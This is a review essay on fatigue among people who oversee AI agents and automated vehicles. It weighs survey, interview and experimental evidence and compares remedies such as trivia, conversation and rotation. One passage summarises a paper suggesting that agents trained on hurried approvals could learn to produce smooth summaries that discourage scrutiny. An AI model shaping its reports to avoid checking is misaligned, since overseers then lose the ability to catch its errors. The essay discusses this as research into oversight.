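In a survey described by the blog Big Medium, people whose work involved a high degree of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those with a low degree. Big Medium writes that oversight "caused" the extra effort, but a survey can't establish this, because people who oversee a lot of AI may have harder jobs anyway.

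The descriptions sound like the programmer's afternoon. The workers most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents. Futurism's *Workers Are Cooked* quotes an engineering manager who kept switching between tools and "double-checking every little thing" until their brain felt cluttered. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* also links using AI for routine tasks to burnout scores, but not to mental fatigue. If handing over routine work left people with too little to do, a question about exceeding their capacity might not have detected it.

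In an experiment with AI coding assistants, Guangrui Fan and colleagues measured the burden of verifying the AI's work and connected it to stress and fatigue, according to *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of their paper. That combination looks more like active fatigue than passive fatigue, although stress and fatigue can also occur together for other reasons.

Several other studies help to explain why checking might be tiring, but they concern workload or the use of AI in general. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased workload when people were trying to understand code. The researchers attribute this to the added task of comparing the AI's explanation with their own understanding of the code. The increase was largely the same for short and long pieces of code. It also persisted after the researchers took the tool away, so they argue that it wasn't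 just the effort of operating the tool. This lasting effect could be a sign of fatigue, but the researchers interpret it as workload.

In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), practitioners said that they worked harder because they had to answer for what the AI produced. One described going through results "line by line". They were again describing effort, which a person could sustain for some time without becoming fatigued.

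*Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026) draws on 1,054 responses from people who used AI for academic work, not people whose job was to oversee it. People described heavy heads, sore eyes and feeling drained after long sessions. They complained about long answers more often than about checking. In 58 responses, people said that long answers made their heads feel heavy, while in six they mentioned restlessness after checking the AI too many times.

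*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which questioned developers at two points in time, describes a move "from doing to supervising". The balance of their work shifted from creating code towards verifying it, but the amount of reviewing did not increase. Some developers may therefore have less to do, which is closer to the conditions for passive fatigue.

### Tutors who reviewed a chatbot

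In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who oversaw a chatbot as part of their real job. For three months, the tutors reviewed the chatbot's conversations with 159 students. Each tutor read at least five a week and commented on how the chatbot should have behaved.

In two workshops, tutors called the work "tiring", "boring" and "tedious", and in the second all eight said it was repetitive. But they found the workload manageable. The four questionnaires covered their psychological needs, the character of the work and the usability of the software, not fatigue, so the only evidence of fatigue comes from remarks in group discussions. By "tiring", the tutors may have meant little more than "dull".

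The tutors' job doesn't fit neatly into either of the programmer's half-days. They had to judge every conversation, so they were not idle, but they did not describe being overloaded. The drone supervisors in Wohleber and colleagues' study also lost engagement while doing light, repetitive work. Reviewing a stream of outputs may cause active fatigue only when the decisions are difficult. When the decisions are easy and similar, it may cause something closer to passive fatigue.

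The tutors were bothered most by not being able to see whether their comments made any difference. The researchers used the comments to change the chatbot only once, in the ninth week, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first. Afterwards, tutors said they would mind the repetition less if their comments had more effect. This agrees with the suggestion from the driving experiments that people become less engaged when they have little control over what they are watching.

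Long hours of reviewing can hardly explain the tiredness, though, since there were only five conversations a week to review. The tutors were also students whose coursework grew heavier towards the end of the semester, and the study had no comparison group. One tutor sounded more resentful than fatigued, calling the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons" because tutors were there to help students.

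Faas and colleagues expect live monitoring to have a similar effect. They think live monitoring is uneventful and reviewing logs afterwards is repetitive, so both leave people with too little stimulation. The tutors only reviewed logs, so the claim about live monitoring is based on earlier research.

### Missing defects while wide awake

*Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026, tested how well people check an agent's work. Thirty-six people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. Participants rated their workload after each task, but the researchers did not measure fatigue.

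Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Fatigue is not an obvious explanation, because participants improved during the session, fixing 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first half and 18 of 35 in the second. Between the halves, the researchers showed participants their results, which probably made some of them more careful and could have masked any fatigue.

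Physiological arousal, measured with a smartwatch, declined gradually over the session. The researchers attributed this to people settling in. The decline could also be an early sign of passive fatigue, but participants still got better at the task.

Trust seems to explain some of the misses better than fatigue does. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single correct task is too short to tire anyone much, but it might restore confidence in the agent. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the difference may not hold up in a larger study.

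The 12 people whom the researchers interviewed beforehand mostly said they didn't check because they were in a hurry, the task didn't matter much, or the agent had done well so far. One person linked tiredness and slouching to being less engaged, which is the study's only direct report of anything like fatigue. It doesn't show whether tiredness made the person less engaged or being less engaged made them tired.

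The experiment also suggests that counting clicks is a poor way to tell active from passive supervision. People spent 62% of the time without typing on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect, compared with 42.5% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, so someone who appears idle while overseeing an agent may be working hard.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

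*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, makes the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." It reports no new data, and the evidence for the four main steps of its argument comes from quite different kinds of work.

| Step | Evidence from work with AI | Evidence from older automation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant requests for approval make people stop reading them | A post by the AI company Anthropic, a working paper and an anonymous website | Cummings and colleagues' drone study |
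| People lose track of what the agent is doing | Interviews with developers and complaints posted online | Research on automation from 1983 to 1995 |
| People lose the skills they need to judge the work | Studies of doctors using AI in colonoscopies and of people writing essays with AI | Bainbridge's argument about operators' skills |
| Careless approvals train agents to produce work that invites careless approval | Studies in which people preferred AI that agreed with them, but no test of the whole process | None |

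The first step is the only one that concerns fatigue, and it has the weakest support. Mitchell and colleagues use "approval fatigue" to mean that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. People might do this because they are tired, because the agent has always been right or because they want to get on with their work, so calling it fatigue assumes one of several possible causes.

The drone study by Cummings and colleagues is also an odd choice of evidence here, because its operators had too little to do, while someone facing a constant stream of permission requests has too much. The study would be better evidence about people watching one dependable agent.

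The developer interviews are relevant to the second step because the developers actually oversaw agents. They described becoming distant from the code they had to review, but people can lose track of code simply because they didn't write it, even when they aren't tired.

The third step has been studied in people working with AI, but the doctors and essay writers were using AI to help with a task, not supervising an agent. Losing a skill also differs from fatigue, because a tired reviewer should recover after a rest, while one who has forgotten how to program needs practice. An organisation that treated every failure of oversight as fatigue might give people breaks when they needed training.

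Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that agents could learn to write smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny. This could happen if developers train agents on people's approvals and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly. The agent would then change as well as the person, whereas the loop between fatigue and checking changes only the person. Fatigue would not be required, since trusting or hurried people could give the same approvals.

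The paper makes a reasonable case that overseeing agents could make people worse at overseeing them. But it assumes that fatigue contributes to this harm and does not show how much of the harm fatigue causes. O'Reilly discusses the programmer Steve Yegge's advice to program with agents for no more than four or five hours a day. That advice may be sensible, but it is an opinion based on experience and does not show how much harm fatigue causes either.

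### How to separate the two fatigues

None of these studies separated active from passive fatigue. Doing so would require measuring engagement, distress and workload in the same people while varying the kind of oversight they do.

Researchers could recruit programmers who already use agents and have them work for two hours on each of four days, at the same time of day and after a normal night's sleep. A decision would come up every half hour on two of the days and every couple of minutes on the other two. The decisions would be easy on one day of each pair, such as approving a harmless command, and would require careful reading of code on the other. The order of the days would vary between people.

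Participants would complete the Dundee questionnaire and a sleepiness scale before and after each session and rate the workload at the end. If Desmond and Hancock's distinction applies to this work, rare, easy decisions should lower engagement without raising distress, and frequent, difficult ones should raise workload and distress more. Frequent, easy decisions would represent jobs like the tutors'. If they lowered engagement as much as rare ones did, being busy would not be enough to prevent passive fatigue.

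After each session, everyone would review the same amount of new code from an agent they hadn't used before, with hidden defects of similar difficulty. Using a new agent would reduce the influence of trust in the earlier one. A fifth day of programming without AI would show whether overseeing agents is more tiring than doing the work oneself.

Half the participants would have to watch the agents throughout, while the rest could do what they liked between decisions. If only the first group lost engagement on the quiet days, having to watch would be the likely cause. If neither group did, passive fatigue might be a smaller problem for people who oversee agents than for drivers.

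## What prevents or relieves passive fatigue?

A driver who is tired after two hours of steering through heavy traffic needs less to do, so cruise control or a quieter road would help. The same remedy could make fatigue worse for someone tired from supervising an automated car, because they already have little to do. This follows from the effort-withdrawal theory, in which people put less effort into a task that looks easy.

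Less work can relieve one kind of fatigue without helping people respond in an emergency. In *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle*, drivers reported less aching in their shoulders with full automation, but they braked more slowly. Asking them only about their shoulders would have wrongly suggested that automation had solved the problem.

Most remedies for passive fatigue give people something extra to do. A remedy may improve how people feel, how steadily they control the car or how quickly they respond to an emergency, but improving one often leaves the others unchanged. The emergency response matters most for safety and is the hardest to study, because researchers can ask a driver about sleepiness every few minutes but can surprise the same driver only once or twice.

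### Trivia games and phone calls

In 2009, Gershon and colleagues tested a trivia game on ten people in a driving simulator. Each person did two 140-minute drives on a monotonous road, one with the game and one without, and the order varied. The game started an hour into the drive.

Over the long drive, people's speed and lane position became more variable, and the game reduced this deterioration. It also made them feel more alert and motivated, and less sleepy. But their arousal rose only briefly, around the times they were playing.

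These drivers were steering the whole time, so the experiment shows that trivia relieves the monotony of manual driving. Drivers were also steering in two studies cited in *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle*, in which a word-association task improved lane keeping. In the one by Atchley and colleagues, the task didn't stop drivers from losing engagement. Better lane keeping doesn't help someone whose car steers itself, so what matters for supervisors is whether an added task keeps them ready to take over.

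The Cincinnati group has tested this in automated cars, with conflicting results. In a 2012 experiment by Neubauer, Matthews and Saxby, drivers who texted or talked on the phone during the automated part of the drive did not brake late in the emergency that followed, but their engagement still fell. In the 2023 experiment, trivia and phone calls relieved tiredness but did not speed up braking. The 2014 paper by Neubauer and colleagues reports that they also relieved the loss of engagement.

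One experiment found a benefit for braking but not for engagement, and the other found the reverse. The researchers suggest that the effect on alertness is fragile and depends on how the extra work is given to the driver. One of the results could also be a fluke. Until someone repeats both experiments with the same calls at the same times, it would be unwise to rely on a phone call to keep a driver ready for an emergency.

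Talking on the phone after the takeover seems to be a bad idea. In *The Relationship Between Cell Phone Use And Management Of Driver Fatigue*, Saxby, Matthews and Neubauer (2017) fatigued drivers with full automation, gave them back control and started a phone conversation shortly afterwards. An emergency happened while they were still talking. The conversation made their lane position somewhat steadier, but they still braked late and were just as disengaged. It also made them worry more about things unrelated to driving.

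The conversation also made passively fatigued drivers less aware of how badly they were driving, which could be a more serious problem. Someone who knows they are impaired can slow down or leave a bigger gap, but a driver who feels fine because the car is staying in its lane has no reason to.

Drivers braked late in the experiment, but this doesn't rule out that talking makes people more alert. The emergency came in the middle of the conversation, so the distraction may have cancelled out any gain in alertness.

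### An interesting task or a dull one

Under conditional automation, the car warns the driver when it needs help, so the driver can do something else until then. In *It's Out of Our Hands Now!*, Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues compared two ways of filling that time. Fifty-six BMW employees each took two simulated motorway rides, with a different tablet task on each. One task was a quiz with four possible answers per question. In the other, letters appeared one at a time, for 10 to 15 seconds each, and people had to touch the screen whenever the letter was a "p" and not a "P", "q" or "d".

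The letter task made people sleepier, and their eyes were closed more of the time as the ride went on. The quiz prevented both changes. After 25 minutes, the car signaled the driver to take over because of either an accident in the lane ahead or a sensor failure in a bend.

The quiz did not help people take over. Neither their takeover times nor the quality of their driving differed significantly between the quiz and the letter task. In the accident scenario, they took 3.14 seconds to take over after the quiz and 2.65 seconds after the letter task. In the sensor failure, they took 2.31 seconds after the quiz and 2.47 seconds after the letter task. There was one crash after each task.

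Jarosch and colleagues suggested that a longer ride might show an effect. A later experiment with 73 people lasted 50 minutes, and this time participants took over less well after a monotonous monitoring task than after a quiz. *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that people braked sooner for a crashed vehicle after the quiz but did not feel any less sleepy. As with the phone calls, feeling and performance did not improve together.

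The length of the ride is a plausible reason for the difference in takeovers, although the emergencies may also have differed. Both experiments compared an interesting tablet task with a boring one, and neither required people to supervise the car. They support giving drivers something engaging to do when they are allowed to look away, but we can learn much less from them about cars whose drivers must watch the road throughout.

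An experiment on supervision would also need a group with no tablet, because the letter task may itself be more tiring than looking out of the window. In the experiment by Coyne and colleagues, people were less fatigued with a memory task than with nothing to do, which suggests that even a fairly dull task may be better than none.

### A voice that asks what you can see

One advantage of conversation is that people can keep their eyes on the road. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, a language-model voice assistant talked to drivers through bone-conduction headphones, which leave the ears open. It asked how alert they felt, what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife.

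Forty people, with an average age of 57, rode in an automated Renault on a closed rural track in Australia. They watched videos for about half an hour and then had nothing to do while the car drove repeated laps. Near the end, the assistant talked to 25 of them for two minutes, while the other 15 continued in silence.

| | Sleepiness before the drive | Before the conversation | After the conversation |
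|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 3.16 | 4.52 | 3.40 |
| Without it | 3.13 | 4.07 | 4.67 |

Drivers rated their sleepiness on the nine-point Karolinska scale, and those without the assistant did so at about the same points in the drive as those with it. Sleepiness changed differently over time in the two groups (p = .006), and two minutes of talking seem to have undone most of the increase. Drivers also fidgeted less during and after the conversation, although some kept yawning and blinking slowly.

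The assistant group was sleepier beforehand, so some of its improvement may be a return towards the average. The assistant had also asked people whether they felt alert before they rated their alertness, so they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Because the second rating came soon after the conversation, the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasted.

The researchers asked drivers to take over on the last lap, but left the results for another paper. For evidence on takeovers, they cite simulator experiments by Mahajan and colleagues, in which a voice gave hazard alerts, reminders and small talk every three minutes during a 30-minute automated drive. Drivers with the voice were less sleepy and had no microsleeps. In a follow-up, drivers with the voice were 39% more likely to take over successfully.

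The voice in Mahajan's study only played recorded messages, so it is unclear whether a language model adds anything. Testing this would require comparing a model with a recording or a human passenger. A model might hold people's interest for longer because it can respond to what they say. Some drivers on the Australian track asked the model for music or a word game, while others found it alerting but boring. Two minutes is too short to tell whether either group would still want to talk to it after a month of commuting.

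### Reading road signs aloud

Another option is to give drivers useful information in a form that is hard to ignore. Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues (2024), in *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, had 39 people steer along a monotonous simulated motorway while the car controlled its own speed. Electronic signs showed messages about roadworks and lane closures. When a message required a lane change, drivers had to take full control by pressing a lever behind the wheel.

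Each person did two drives, about 90 minutes in total, and in one of them the car also read the messages aloud. On average, people responded 158 metres before the sign with the spoken messages and 67 metres before it without them, a difference of about three seconds at 110 km/h. They also got slightly more messages right, though they already got about 98% right without the speech.

Most of the extra distance came from the design, because the voice started 250 metres before the sign, too far away for anyone to read it. The extra distance helps drivers, but it isn't evidence that they were more alert.

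To test alertness, the researchers had the car in front brake from time to time. Spoken messages did not speed up drivers' braking. However, people who heard the messages in their first drive braked faster in both drives than those who heard them in their second, averaging 1.8 seconds compared with 2.15. Pi-Ruano and colleagues think the messages made people more alert and that this carried over into the second drive. They argue that in the other group, the messages came too late to do more than offset the fatigue from the first drive.

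The recordings of brain activity fit this account, since alpha power rose from the first drive to the second only in people who started without the spoken messages. But a simpler explanation for the braking times is that one group of about 20 people happened to be faster than the other. The two groups already differed before the experiment in how prone they were to mind-wandering. Also, if the messages had made people more alert, the slower group should have improved clearly when it got them.

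The researchers acknowledge that a beep might have worked just as well. Drivers also had to deal with about a hundred events in each drive, far more than on a quiet motorway.

### Does the extra task distract people from monitoring?

Secondary tasks such as answering trivia questions can distract a supervisor from monitoring, especially if they need the same senses. *Crash Risk and Mobile Device Use Based on Fatigue and Drowsiness Factors*, a study of truck drivers, found that visually demanding phone use was associated with a higher risk of safety-critical events, and hands-free conversation with a lower one. Drivers may save their calls for easy stretches of road, so the lower risk doesn't prove that talking protects them. But the results suggest that looking at a phone is much more dangerous than talking on one hands-free.

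A task can also distract people because it is about the road. In Mishler and Chen's experiment, questions that made people look around the scene helped less than general-knowledge questions. The Australian assistant also asked people to look around. One person interviewed for *Small Talk, Big Impact?* pointed out that being asked what you can see might make you take your eyes off the road. Asking about things straight ahead, or about something unrelated to the road, would reduce this problem.

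Whether conversation is worth the distraction depends largely on how long its benefit lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fatigued driver misses 20% of hazards. Conversation raises this to 30% while the driver is talking, but leaves them alert enough to miss only 12% the rest of the time. Talking for a quarter of the journey would reduce the overall share of hazards missed to 16.5%, but talking for half of it would increase the share to 21%. If the benefit ends when the conversation does, any amount of talking increases the share of hazards missed.

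Gershon's trivia game affected arousal only briefly, but people drove better while they were playing, so a conversation may not always do harm while it lasts. Researchers could find out by counting the hazards people miss during the added task as well as after it. Most experiments in automated cars have measured only what happened after the task.

Without a conversation, people may distract themselves anyway. Cummings and colleagues' drone operators were distracted for almost half of their session, although the researchers did nothing to distract them. A short conversation that stops when something happens could be safer than the distractions people find for themselves.

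The best way around the objection may be to make the added activity part of the monitoring, such as by having air traffic controllers click on each aircraft that enters their airspace. That result comes from a vigilance task, though, and constant clicking could become automatic, as pressing the pedal does for train drivers. An action that required the person to look at something and decide would probably work better.

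### Giving control back

*Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving* is the closest test of whether periodically handing the driving back to people would relieve fatigue caused by having nothing to do. Drivers who could choose when to automate were no less fatigued and were slower to steer in an emergency. Distress also rose more in those who used the automation, especially if they were prone to fatigue.

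This counts against leaving the decision to drivers, particularly since tired drivers were more likely to switch the automation on. It is weaker evidence against a fixed schedule. The study compared these drivers with people who drove manually throughout, so it shows that occasional automation is no better than none, but not whether occasional manual driving is better than uninterrupted automation.

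The best evidence for reallocating tasks between person and machine on a schedule is the flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which doing so improved monitoring. But the participants were doing several tasks at once, and the researchers measured missed failures, not fatigue.

In the van experiments, drivers still braked late after about two minutes back in control, which suggests that a few moments of driving would not be enough to restore normal braking. Drivers should get back control of the pedals as well as the wheel, because using the pedals could help whether the late braking comes from fatigue or from lack of practice.

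However, people steer less accurately in the first seconds after taking back control, and a car that handed it back every ten minutes would create six such moments an hour. These handovers would be safer on an empty, straight road with plenty of warning, but manual driving is also least stimulating on such roads.

### Shorter watches, breaks and rotation

The case for shorter watches rests mostly on how performance declines over time. In laboratory vigilance tasks, most of the drop in people's detection of signals comes in the first 15 minutes. If supervising automation follows the same pattern, a 30-minute watch would already include most of the decline, and only very short watches would prevent it.

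Studies of people supervising automation suggest a longer limit. Drone operators neglected more images after the first 45 minutes, and the drivers in the Liaoning experiment responded more slowly from about the same time. These figures are a reasonable starting point for a schedule, but they depend heavily on the task and don't show that stopping at 40 minutes would restore alertness.

Short breaks may not be enough either. The Liaoning drivers pulled over every ten minutes to fill in a workload questionnaire, and the decline still appeared. In the experiment by Pi-Ruano and colleagues, people rested for ten minutes between the two drives, but alpha power still rose in the group that started without spoken messages. Neither experiment was designed to test breaks, and filling in a questionnaire provides little rest. A proper test would compare people who take breaks of different lengths with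 people who take none, and then have all of them deal with the same failure.

Rotation means that someone else takes over the watch while the first person does a different kind of work. This could help more than a break if people need something to do. It would help less if they only moved from one quiet screen to another. None of the driving and drone experiments described here rotated people, so the argument for rotation comes from vigilance research.

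Rotation also takes time, because the new person has to find out what is going on. The plant operators Bainbridge described arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to do this. If each person needs 15 minutes alongside the previous one, the overlap adds half to the staff time for a 30-minute watch, but only an eighth for a two-hour watch. Very short watches therefore make sense only where a newcomer can understand the situation quickly. A driver who is alone can't rotate and can only stop.

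Anyone who is short of sleep still needs rest. A trivia game might keep such a driver awake for a while, but it does not replace sleep.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Measured benefit | Measured cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia during a long manual drive | More alert, less sleepy, steadier driving | None reported | Moderate for monotony, but only ten people and no automation |
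| Texting, calls or trivia during automation | Normal braking in one experiment, less tiredness in another | None clear | Weak, because the results conflict |
| Phone call after the takeover | Somewhat steadier lane position | More worry and less awareness of poor driving; braking still slow | One experiment, with a result that argues against it |
| Quiz while the car drives | Less sleepiness after 25 minutes; better takeovers after 50 | None significant | Moderate where the driver need not watch the road |
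| Conversation with a language model | Sleepiness fell from 4.52 to 3.40 | Not measured, though some people thought it could distract | Weak: one two-minute conversation, and no takeover results |
| Spoken road-sign messages | Responses to signs about 90 metres sooner | None found | Good for reading signs, weak for alertness |
| Letting drivers choose when to automate | None | More distress in those who used it, slower steering in an emergency | Moderate evidence that it does not help |
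| Giving back control on a schedule | Better monitoring in flight simulation | Less accurate steering just after a takeover | Borrowed from multitasking experiments |
| Shorter watches and rotation | Not measured directly in these experiments | Time needed for handovers | Inferred from how performance declines over time |
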